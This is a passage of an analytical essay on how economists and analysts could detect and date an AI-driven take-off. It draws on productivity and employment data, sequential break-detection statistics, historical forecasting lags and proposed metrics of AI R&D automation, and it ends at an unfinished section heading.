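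### What an economic take-off would look like

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what official statistics should show if computers were about to make growth explode. He defines the singularity as the time when the economy starts to grow by more than 20% a year. In his model, firms produce output from labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software that improve quickly. Output then grows at

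g(Y) = α·[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)·g(L),

where g is a growth rate, K the stock of capital, A its quality, L labour, and α the share of income that goes to the owners of capital.

The effect of better computers on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use σ% more of it relative to labour. When σ is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, capital's share of income, α, shrinks towards zero, and better computers eventually stop mattering. When σ is above 1, α rises towards 1 and output depends almost entirely on capital. Output then grows ever faster relative to the capital stock, and because firms and households invest a fixed share of output, growth keeps rising. Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ at 1.25 and capital whose quality improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart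 after about 70 years, and passed 20% a year when capital's share of income reached about 80%.

He then compared this prediction with US data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Data | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | earlier studies and recent data | ambiguous | none |
| Productivity growth rises | total factor productivity, 1890–2014 | fails | none |
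| Capital's share of income rises | non-labour income, 1948–2015 | passes | about 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | private capital and output since 1960 | fails | none |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | private assets, 1960–2012 | passes | more than a century away |
| Hidden gains appear outside the computer industry | productivity of other industries to 2014 | fails | none |

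Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined. Its growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus's last test addresses an objection by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that statisticians overlook much of what Silicon Valley produces. If computers were improving faster than the statistics showed, the industries that use them should appear to produce more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad rise of this kind.

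The evidence from both tests that passed is weak. Capital's share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. But Nordhaus counts everything except labour compensation as capital income, including depreciation and some earnings of the self-employed, and he doesn't know why the share rose. Information capital also made up a growing share of all capital, but this was mostly because of software and other intellectual property, and the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen.

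Nordhaus separately tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their budgets on goods that are quickly becoming cheaper, which would raise average growth. He compared prices and spending in 89 categories since 1929 and found a slight tendency for spending to shift away from such goods, which lowers growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift toward them could not have produced a singularity in his model, because a singularity requires substitution in production.

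The projected dates are much less certain than the signs of the tests. In this kind of model, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to (AK/L) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. For capital's share to rise from 40% to 80%, that ratio must increase sixfold. At σ = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so effective capital per worker must grow by a factor of 6⁵, or about 7,800. At 10% growth a year, that would take 94 years, compared with 38 years if σ is 2 and more than two centuries if σ is 1.1. Nordhaus found that estimates of σ for the whole economy are close to 1 and can't be reliably distinguished from 1.

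He also gets his dates by extrapolating the old trend, which assumes no break before the threshold. We can use them to estimate how far away a take-off would be if AI didn't change the pace, but not to determine whether AI has begun to change it.

The conclusion changed little in later versions. Robin Hanson, discussing an early draft in *Failed Singularity Model*, reported that the data contradicted four of six predictions. The 2017 revision reclassified one of the four as "ambiguous". A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises the published version, Nordhaus (2021), as concluding that the singularity will not come before 2100.

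We can update the income test with newer figures. Labour's share of output in US nonfarm business fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, leaving a non-labour share of 47%. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, the non-labour share would reach 80% in about 2096. To get there by 2036, it would have to rise by 3.3 points a year, seven times as fast. Labour's share is falling, as his model predicts, but too slowly to suggest that a take-off is near.

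### US productivity since 2023

Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. It is published every quarter, while total factor productivity takes longer because statisticians must also measure capital. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that nonfarm business productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, with output up 3.7% and hours up 0.1%. Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, the figure in the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

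The quarterly rates swing widely, and the Bureau often revises them by half a point or more.

| Quarter | Earlier estimates, annual rate | Later estimate, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8%, then 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | not yet revised |

Revisions to GDP also change estimates of productivity, as happened for the first quarter of 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that weaker investment and consumer spending lowered the estimate of GDP growth from 2.0% to 1.6%, and that productivity growth fell with it. By September, productivity growth was back at 0.8% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

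The third-quarter productivity estimate will probably be revised in the other direction. It came out on 5 November, before the government raised its estimate of GDP growth for the same quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% on 25 November (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*; RTTNews, 2026, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*). Because nonfarm business accounts for roughly three-quarters of GDP, third-quarter productivity growth could end up between 4.5% and 5% if the estimate of hours stays the same. Growth over the year would rise only to about 2.4%.

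Year-on-year growth is steadier, but it depends on which quarters the window covers. It was 2.9% in the first quarter of 2026, when the window included the two very strong quarters of mid-2025. By the third quarter, those two quarters had dropped out and year-on-year growth had fallen to 2.1%, even though quarterly growth had risen since the first quarter. An analyst who looked only at yearly rates would have seen a speed-up in May and a slowdown in November.

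Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The recent rate is barely above the average of 2.1% since 1947. Many analysts measure from a later date. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and finds growth of 2.7% a year from then to the third quarter of 2025. Productivity grew by 2.1% over the following year, which brings the average since the start of 2023 to about 2.5%.

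A rise from 1.5% to 2.5% could be noise. If quarterly rates vary independently around their average by about 3 points, the difference in average rate between the 48 quarters before 2020 and the 15 quarters since 2023 has a standard error of about 0.9 points. A gap of one point or more, in either direction, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence is weaker still because this calculation treats 2023 as a date fixed in advance, but Batten chose it after seeing the data. Even if the break is real, an analyst could date a shift of this size only to within 17 years on either side, as in the earlier example.

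### AI or the business cycle?

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued in early 2026 that an AI effect was already visible in US productivity. The figures available then fit his view well. Productivity had grown at annual rates above 4% for two quarters in a row. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the latest jump to heavy business investment in AI. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* reported a series of solid increases since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, though it warned against reading much into single quarters.

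Data from later in 2026 give some further support. Output is still growing with almost no extra hours. In nonfinancial corporations, productivity rose by 3.1% in the year to the second quarter, almost a percentage point more than in nonfarm business as a whole. The gains are also coming from outside manufacturing, whose productivity has grown by only 0.5% a year since 2019. We would expect language models to help most in office work and other services.

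The timing is harder to explain if AI was the main cause. ChatGPT was one month old at the start of 2023, and a year later fewer than 5% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Unless those firms were much larger than average, each would have had to raise its output per hour by more than 20% in a year to add one percentage point to national productivity growth. AI could have added to growth in 2025 and 2026, but something else must have started the acceleration.

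The business cycle is the most obvious possible explanation for the recent productivity growth. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) describes this growth as the reversal of a slump. Firms hired very quickly in 2022, and output per hour fell because production did not rise as fast as staff numbers. Productivity recovered when those firms then grew without hiring. A trend measured from the bottom of such a slump will look steep because it includes the recovery. This explanation becomes weaker each year the growth continues, because a recovery should end once productivity is back on its old path. Productivity is now almost 5% above that path if the path rose by 1.5% a year from the end of 2019, but has only just returned to it if the path rose by the long-run average of 2.1%.

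Changes in the workforce can also raise average productivity without any new technology. Nela Richardson, chief economist of the payroll company ADP, says in The Business Times' *US companies added 76,000 jobs in November* (2026) that job turnover is the lowest she has seen outside the pandemic. New employees are usually less productive while they learn the job. Suppose they produce 30% less per hour in their first year, and their share of all hours falls from 12% to 8%. Output per hour then rises by about 1.2% because the average worker has more experience. This would be a one-time gain that ended once turnover settled at its new rate, and it would reverse if hiring picked up again.

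Data revisions can also move a break date, and a revision of 1% in the level of productivity can be enough to move it by about a year. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left output unchanged. Estimated productivity growth rose in each of those quarters, and the average since 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, partly because the release also added a new quarter. The new figures may well be better than the old ones, but part of the speed-up that people discussed in early 2026 came from the revision to hours.

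AI may explain some of the growth since 2025, but the aggregate figures can't separate its effect from that of these other causes. Comparing industries or firms that adopted AI at different times would be more useful than adding more quarters of national averages.

### How AI investment enters GDP

AI can raise GDP growth long before it makes anyone more productive, because companies have to build and equip data centres. GDP adds up what buyers spend and then removes what was made abroad:

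GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

Suppose a cloud company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. The formula subtracts imports because the investment figure already includes them and GDP counts only domestic production. The subtraction doesn't mean that imports make the country poorer.

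How much AI investment adds to US GDP depends on how much of the money is spent on American goods. The forecasts of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta imply that their capital spending will rise by more than $300 billion in 2026, equal to about 1% of US GDP. If all of the increase were spent in the United States on American goods, it would add about one percentage point to nominal GDP growth. If 60% went on imports, it would add 0.4 points. The actual contribution is smaller still because some of the data centres are in other countries.

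A chart of investment alone therefore exaggerates how much of the economy's growth depends on AI. Figures for a single quarter can also mislead if chips arrive in one quarter and are installed in a data centre in the next. Imports rise first. Inventories should rise at the same time, but statisticians may record the two changes at different times.

AI has recently raised growth through consumption as well. Head Topics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributes the upward revision of third-quarter US GDP growth to 4.3% mainly to AI-related consumer spending and business investment. Investment grew at an annual rate of 21.8%. Consumption grew by 4.2%, led by rich households whose shares had gained value before a recent sell-off of AI stocks. Spending by people whose shares have risen adds to GDP, but it doesn't show whether AI helps anyone do their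 work.

More investment does not by itself raise productivity. If building data centres increases hours worked and output by 1% each, GDP grows but output per hour stays the same. Once open, a data centre does raise output per hour, because it produces a great deal with very few staff, but much of that gain comes from having more capital per worker. In Nordhaus's equation, if capital's share is 40%, then 5% more capital per hour of work raises labour productivity by 2% even if technology does not improve.

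Total factor productivity removes this effect, so it is a better series for dating a technological break. But it is also hard to measure, partly because analysts must estimate how fast chips lose their value. A chip that is out of date after three years adds much less to the capital stock than one that lasts six.

### The productivity J-curve

A technology can also raise productivity for some time before the statistics show it, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts AI has to clean up its data, retrain staff and redesign how people work together. This work is an investment, because it takes time now and raises output later. National accounts include the hours spent on it but mostly do not count it as output, so measured productivity is too low while firms are investing. Later, the firms produce more without having to reorganise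 further, and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity.

In the next example, hours are constant and true output grows by 2% every year. Firms first increase their unmeasured investment and then reduce it.

| Year | True output | Unmeasured investment | Measured output | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 102.0 | 2 | 100.0 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 104.0 | 4 | 100.0 | 0.0% |
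| 3 | 106.1 | 4 | 102.1 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 108.2 | 2 | 106.2 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 110.4 | 0 | 110.4 | 3.9% |

Measured growth stops in year one and later runs at about 4%, so a break test would find both a slowdown and a speed-up even though true growth never changed. The error comes from changes in unmeasured investment, so measured growth is almost right in year three, when that investment is high but stable.

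The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI over slow early productivity growth, but it is much weaker as evidence that AI is raising productivity now. Supporters can read slow growth as the curve's first phase and fast growth as its second, so neither result could prove them wrong. Fast growth could also come from the business cycle, or from a technology that helped immediately and needed little reorganisation.

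To test the idea that unmeasured investment is hiding growth, economists would have to commit to a size and a date. The plausible size is limited. US businesses produce well over $20 trillion a year, so for the statistics to understate growth by one point a year, unmeasured investment would have to rise by more than $200 billion every year. That is conceivable for two or three years, given what firms spend on AI, but after ten years unmeasured investment would exceed $2 trillion a year. An increase that large should show up in the hours staff spend on training, in consultants' fees and in the number of people working on software for their own employer.

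If AI follows a J-curve, measured productivity should fall and then rise first in the firms that began reorganising around AI first. We should start to doubt the J-curve if early adopters had gone several years without spending more on reorganisation and were still no more productive than similar firms that had waited. Simply comparing users with non-users would not be enough, because well-run firms may both adopt early and grow faster for other reasons.

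### Young workers in exposed jobs

Total employment shows no sign of a break. Private employers added 76,000 jobs in November 2026, according to ADP, and both hiring and layoffs are low. If AI affects jobs, the effect should appear first in particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of this, uses ADP's payroll records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It includes only firms that appear in the records throughout, so firms joining or leaving ADP cannot change the totals.

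The researchers match each employee's job title to a standard occupation and rank occupations by exposure to AI. Their main measure uses ratings made with GPT-4 of how far language models could take over the tasks in each job. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure and compare employment in each group with its level in November 2022.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
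|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

The headline result comes from the last two rows. If young people's employment in exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, it would stand at 110. Instead it stands at 89, which is 19% lower (89/110 = 0.81). The researchers found no comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations among experienced workers.

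Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The gap is largest in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help with a task. Base pay has hardly responded. Young workers also lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge learned from books, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on practice.

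Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment growth for young workers fell behind that of older ones from the start of 2023. Their chart can make this date look more exact than it is, because the researchers set every line to 1 in November 2022, so the lines meet there whatever happened before.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports a shortfall on the same measure of 15% with data to July 2025 and 19% with data to June 2026. In logarithms, the gap widened by about 0.06 a year up to July 2025 and by 0.05 a year after that. It has therefore grown at a roughly steady pace, with no sign of speeding up as the models improved. If we extend the recent pace backwards, the gap reaches zero in about June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, but rounding in the two percentages alone allows any date from spring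 2021 to spring 2023.

### Other causes of the gap

The study compares young workers with older ones, and jobs more exposed to AI with less exposed ones. This controls for anything that affects all young workers equally, or all ages equally within an occupation. A fall in demand for software, for example, should also have reduced employment among older programmers.

The age pattern is less distinctive evidence of AI than it first seems, because firms adjusted by hiring less. When a company stops hiring, its older employees stay and the entry-level jobs disappear. Any hiring freeze concentrated in occupations exposed to AI would therefore produce a gap among young workers, whatever caused the freeze.

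Interest rates could have caused such a freeze. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists gave this explanation soon after the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, and software firms and other businesses that depend on cheap finance hire many people for exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates or leave out technology firms. The continued widening is good evidence against rates as the only cause, though the test would have been cleaner if rates had stayed down. The central bank is now raising them again, so the AI and interest-rate explanations both predict that the gap will grow in 2027.

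Hiring also weakened before anyone could have used ChatGPT at work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites studies from the United States and Britain that find similar effects on young workers beginning in 2022. Few managers had reason to cut back in anticipation of AI before ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022, so a fall in job postings earlier that year fits the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom much better than it fits AI.

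Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging around the pandemic. By their account, the relative position of exposed jobs had returned to about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and then fell below it. The whole decline is therefore not just a return to normal, but this doesn't show that a new cause took over in November 2022, because a decline already under way could have continued past the pre-pandemic level.

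Remote work is a plausible rival explanation for the gap because jobs that people can do from home are mostly computer jobs, which also tend to be exposed to AI. Managers may find it harder to train beginners remotely and so prefer experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using data on which jobs people can do remotely and Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work by occupation. The gap remained, which counts against remote work as the full explanation, although these controls remove only the part of its effect that the occupational data capture.

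Education makes a bigger difference. The gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar levels of education. Demand for graduates may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge people acquire in formal education, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. We can't tell from the payroll data which explanation is right. It would help to compare graduate jobs that need the same amount of schooling but differ in how well AI can do them.

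The best evidence that AI caused the divergence is the difference between automating and assisting uses, which neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce. But the main classification of these uses is based on how people used Anthropic's Claude in early 2025, two years after the divergence began. Causation could also partly run the other way, because firms that were short of junior staff for other reasons may have turned to AI to do the juniors' tasks.

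Comparing workers within the same firm and month would rule out many company-wide hiring freezes as an explanation. These estimates point in the same direction as the simple comparison, but they became more sensitive to the researchers' choices after the researchers improved their data processing. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brookings, a US think tank, describes this field of research as still in its "first inning".

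The sample may explain part of that difference. It contains few firms with fewer than ten employees, and the main results follow only firms that existed throughout the study period. ADP's broader figures show that establishments with fewer than 20 employees provided more than half of US job growth over the past year, though they account for little more than a quarter of employment. If young people who would once have joined a large company now start at small or new ones, the study would capture the drop in hiring at large companies but miss many of the jobs these people took instead.

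## How long after a transition can it be recognised?

If productivity growth changed pace in 2023, economists may not be able to tell for years. Detecting a new break is a different task from dating an old one. To date the productivity slowdown of 1973, an economist can use decades of data from before and after it. An analyst who suspects that AI progress sped up last quarter has only a few new observations, and must either announce the change now and risk a false alarm or wait for more data.

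### Testing while the data arrive

The F test described earlier is designed for a single run on a fixed set of data. An analyst who repeats such a test after every release risks a false positive each time. Suppose a series has no break, and a forecaster checks every quarter at the 5% level whether the average forecast error so far differs from zero. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five checks, 19% after ten, 25% after twenty and 32% after fifty.

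Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that an analyst who keeps testing against a fixed threshold as new data arrive will eventually find a nonexistent break with probability one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The sum of n independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, is typically about √n in size, but its largest swings, measured in units of √n, grow like √(2 ln ln n). This growth is extremely slow but has no limit, so the swings eventually pass any fixed threshold.

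Chu and colleagues propose two procedures that keep the total risk of a false alarm at a chosen level. In both, the analyst first fits a model to a period without breaks. The fluctuation procedure re-estimates the model as data arrive and compares the new coefficients with the original ones. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure uses the original model to forecast each new observation and adds up the errors. It raises an alarm when the total crosses a boundary, which moves outwards over time to allow for the repeated checks. In their simulations, the delay before an alarm depended on the size of the change, the noise and how long after monitoring started the break occurred.

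An older kind of CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed for industrial quality control in 1954, makes it easy to calculate typical delays. It keeps a running total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − δ/2),

where xₜ is the new observation, μ the old average and δ the size of the rise that the analyst wants to catch. Before the rise, each step lowers the total by δ/2 on average, so it stays close to zero. Afterwards each step adds δ/2 on average, and the total climbs until it reaches the alarm level.

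If quarterly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and economists accept one false alarm every fifty years on average, a standard approximation gives an average delay of eight years in detecting a rise of 1 point. For a rise of 3 points, the average delay is a little under two years. If US productivity growth did rise by 1 point at the start of 2023, this method would typically detect it around the end of 2030.

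### Watching many series at once

AI analysts also follow many indicators, which raises the risk of a false alarm. Testing twenty independent series once at the 5% level carries a 64% risk (1 − 0.95²⁰), the same as testing twenty independent dates. If analysts test all twenty series every quarter for five years, the risk is above 99%.

The table assumes twenty series with normally distributed noise, each tested once for an upward break. Most AI series are correlated, which makes false alarms rarer but more misleading.

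| Correlation between any two series | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of alarms when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 19% | 5 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

In every row, the expected number of false alarms is one. When the correlation is higher, false alarms are more likely to occur together, so a single shared error can cause five alarms that look like five separate confirmations. This could happen with the ECI and METR's time horizons because they cover many of the same models.

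A simple protection is to divide the 5% by the number of series, which for 20 series means testing each at 0.25%. This keeps the overall risk at or below 5%, however the series are correlated. But it raises the threshold for each series from 1.64 to 2.81 standard errors, so a lasting shift in an average needs roughly three times as many observations to reach it.

### A simulated doubling of AI progress

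Ho and colleagues tested how quickly benchmark scores would reveal a sudden acceleration in AI. They simulated models whose capability rose at a constant rate until the start of 2027 and at a faster constant rate afterwards, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. Their example simulation covers ten years and includes 600 models and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They estimated capabilities from the simulated scores alone, fitted a kinked line to the record-setting models and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

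With moderate noise, this method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models accelerated. Larger accelerations made little difference to detection time. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

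The method also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations without an acceleration, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. A line through a few recent records can easily be twice as steep as the old trend by chance. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, only 23% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc, recommend it only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look, and suggest that proper sequential tests might do better.

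Two to three months is also close to a best case, because the example settings include 60 models a year and a scatter equal to about one month of progress, and they leave out the delay between training and release. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's main text reports accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times while its appendix lists 2.5 and 5.

The speed-up of 2024 took much longer to recognise. When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real scores, the slope after April 2024 was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the factor of two they required. The method would therefore have missed a change that most analysts now accept. In December 2025, Epoch AI published its estimate of the break, dating it to twenty months earlier.

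### How long economists took to see past breaks

The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* dates the two most recent lasting changes in US productivity growth to about the start of 1997, when growth rose, and the start of 2005, when it fell. Growth averaged 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1996, 2.9% over the following decade and 1.6% from then until 2022. Both shifts were larger than the one economists are debating now.

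*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the long-run forecasts available at the time from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

| Start of year | CBO | CEA | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
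| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

The CBO began to raise its forecast in 1998, but the other two barely moved until 2000, three years after the speed-up. Much of the delay came from early data that understated growth. In January 1997, official figures put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.7%. By January 1999, revisions had raised that estimate to 2.5%. A forecaster who relied on the published figures in 1997 had good reason to think that growth was slowing.

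Part of the jump in 2000 came from a change in measurement rather than recognition of a break. In late 1999, US statisticians revised how they measured output, which raised measured GDP growth by 0.4 percentage points a year in 1987–94 and 0.2 points in 1995–98. The professional forecasters said this revision accounted for about 0.2 points of the 0.7-point increase in their long-run estimates.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule, the Kalman filter, reproduces the forecasts well:

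new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate).

With annual data, the preferred λ is 0.115, so forecasters move about a ninth of the way towards each year's figure. After n years, they have accepted 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ of a lasting change, which is 22% after two years and half after 5.7 years. In the late 1990s the forecasts eventually moved faster than this because revisions changed the figures for several past years at once.

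A λ of 0.22 would cut the time to reach half to 2.8 years, but the estimate would also react more to noise. By 2004 it would have risen 1.7 points above its 1995 level, when the published forecasts had risen by about one point. The best λ depends on φ, the variance of yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of temporary fluctuations:

λ = (φ/2)·(−1 + √(1 + 4/φ)).

A λ of 0.115 corresponds to a φ of about 0.015, so the typical yearly change in the trend is about an eighth as large as the typical fluctuation around it. Slow learning is then right, but only if the trend drifts a little every year. If the trend stays constant for decades and then shifts abruptly, the rule reacts too slowly.

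Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, built a model for abrupt shifts of this kind. It assumes that the economy switches between high-growth and low-growth regimes, and it estimates the probability of each. Along with productivity, it uses pay and consumer spending per hour of work, because growth theory predicts that all three follow the same long-run trend. A change that all three series share is easier to see than a change in productivity alone.

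In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), Kahn and Rich ran the model on the data that economists had in August of each year. The probability of high growth rose clearly in 1998. By 1999, about two years after the speed-up, it had almost reached the value calculated with later data. Most forecasters recognised the speed-up a year later than this, but Kahn and Rich designed the model after the speed-up, when they already knew that growth could return to a high rate.

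The slowdown of 2005 was a fairer test, because the model already existed. From mid-2005, weak pay growth led the model to signal a possible return to low growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay growth upwards, the signal faded, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich reported that the trend was still strong. The Cleveland Fed now dates the slowdown to the start of 2005, so the first warning was right, and the improved data led Kahn and Rich to withdraw it. By August 2007 the model's estimates again pointed clearly to low growth. Economists had been even slower in the 1970s, when the CEA cut its trend estimate in steps from 2.8% to 1.5% and finished only in 1979, six years after the slowdown.

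In August 2024 the same model still put the economy in the low-growth regime. By November, with one more quarter of data and revisions going back to 2018, the probability of high growth since early 2023 had risen to 41%. The revisions added 0.21 points a year to productivity growth since late 2019, and a larger amount to growth in pay and consumption. The Cleveland Fed warns that earlier rises in this probability sometimes proved false, mostly around recessions. The model may also classify a moderate speed-up poorly, because its two regimes have trend growth of 1.3% and 3.0%, and the 2.5% average since 2023 lies between them.

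### Recession dates

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when US recessions began and ended. Its members examine monthly data on personal income without government transfers, two measures of employment, consumer spending, sales by manufacturers and traders, and industrial production, and they adjust the dollar figures for inflation. They have no fixed formula, though in recent decades they have given most weight to income and payroll employment. They look for a decline that is deep, spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, then choose the month in which activity peaked.

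The committee prefers a late decision to one that it may have to change.

| Recession began | Delay before announcement | Recession ended | Delay before announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 5 months | July 1980 | 12 months |
| July 1981 | 6 months | November 1982 | 8 months |
| July 1990 | 9 months | March 1991 | 21 months |
| March 2001 | 8 months | November 2001 | 20 months |
| December 2007 | 12 months | June 2009 | 15 months |
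| February 2020 | 4 months | April 2020 | 15 months |

The NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee announced the start of the 1990 recession a month after the recession had ended, and the start of the 2001 recession in the month it ended. Its shortest delay in announcing a recession followed the huge fall in activity in early 2020, as we would expect if large changes are easier to detect.

The committee took about twice as long to confirm the end of a recession as its beginning, because an early recovery may not last. Confirming a lasting acceleration in AI is a similar problem, and probably a harder one. Output and employment fall in a recession, so their peak is visible once the data are final. An AI series that speeds up rises both before and after the change, so the analyst has to judge how much the slope has changed.

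### Measuring the automation of AI research

Analysts might get an earlier warning by looking inside AI companies. If AI begins to do much of the research, staff could see this before the resulting models are trained, released and tested. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics of automation and its effects on progress and human oversight. Several could help to date a change:

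| Metric | What might show a change | Main difficulty for dating |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time use | less time on tasks that AI can do | needs tracking software and raises privacy concerns |
| Use of computing power | a larger share goes to running AI inside the company | companies must classify each use |
| Capital share of research spending | computing costs grow relative to pay | rises with any expansion of computing power |
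| Number of researchers | fewer people do the same work | a growing company may hire anyway |
| AI permission lists | AI may take more actions without human approval | permission doesn't show actual use |
| Compute efficiency | less computing power is needed for the same performance | public estimates are very uncertain |

The capital share, for example, can easily mislead. Suppose a company spends $7 billion on computing power for research and $3 billion on staff, a capital share of 70%. If it triples its spending on computing power and automates nothing, the share rises to 88%. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If the capital share rose while researchers spent less time on experiments and the company used more of its computing power to run AI agents, automation would be a much more likely cause.

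Permission lists can help date a transition because a rule changes on a particular day, but practice may change earlier or later. A company could record when it first allowed AI to start a large experiment without approval. Staff may have been approving every request without reading it for months before that, or may hardly use the new permission.

Compute efficiency is the measure closest to the pace of research, and Chan and colleagues expect large, sustained gains in it if AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Outsiders would struggle to detect these gains because existing estimates are so uncertain. If AI doubled the pace, two years of gains would fit into one, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold, still within their range of one- to fifty-fold.

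The most widely quoted figures cover only part of the research process. Chan and colleagues note that AI generates half of the new code at Google, but research also involves choosing ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. If coding took 40% of researchers' time and AI halved that, the same research would take 80% as long, a speed-up of only 1.25 times. The speed-up would be smaller if researchers still had to wait for computing power.

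Almost all of this evidence would come from the developers. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish flattering test results, and warn that they may omit weaker ones or report them selectively. Outsiders can estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources, but not permissions or how researchers spend their time. For sensitive metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly published as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect the companies but obscure a change at one of them. If one of four equally large developers doubled its pace, the industry average would rise by only 25%.

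Inside access doesn't guarantee a quick answer either. In November 2026, METR reported on an acceleration at Anthropic that it dated to October 2025. Much of the delay was because the evaluators didn't start work until August. Regular measurements could shorten the delay, but a monitoring test also needs a stable period for comparison. If a company starts tracking its researchers' time after AI has taken over much of their coding, it can measure further changes but will have no record of how they worked before.

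## Is there a single marker that dates take-off in every series?

Recessions have official start dates because a committee has settled what counts as a recession. Nobody has done this for take-off, the period in which AI progress or economic growth becomes much faster than before. Several definitions are in use, and they describe different events. A synchronous marker, one datable signal that appears at the same time in many separate records, would have to mark one of these events.

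### Three definitions of take-off

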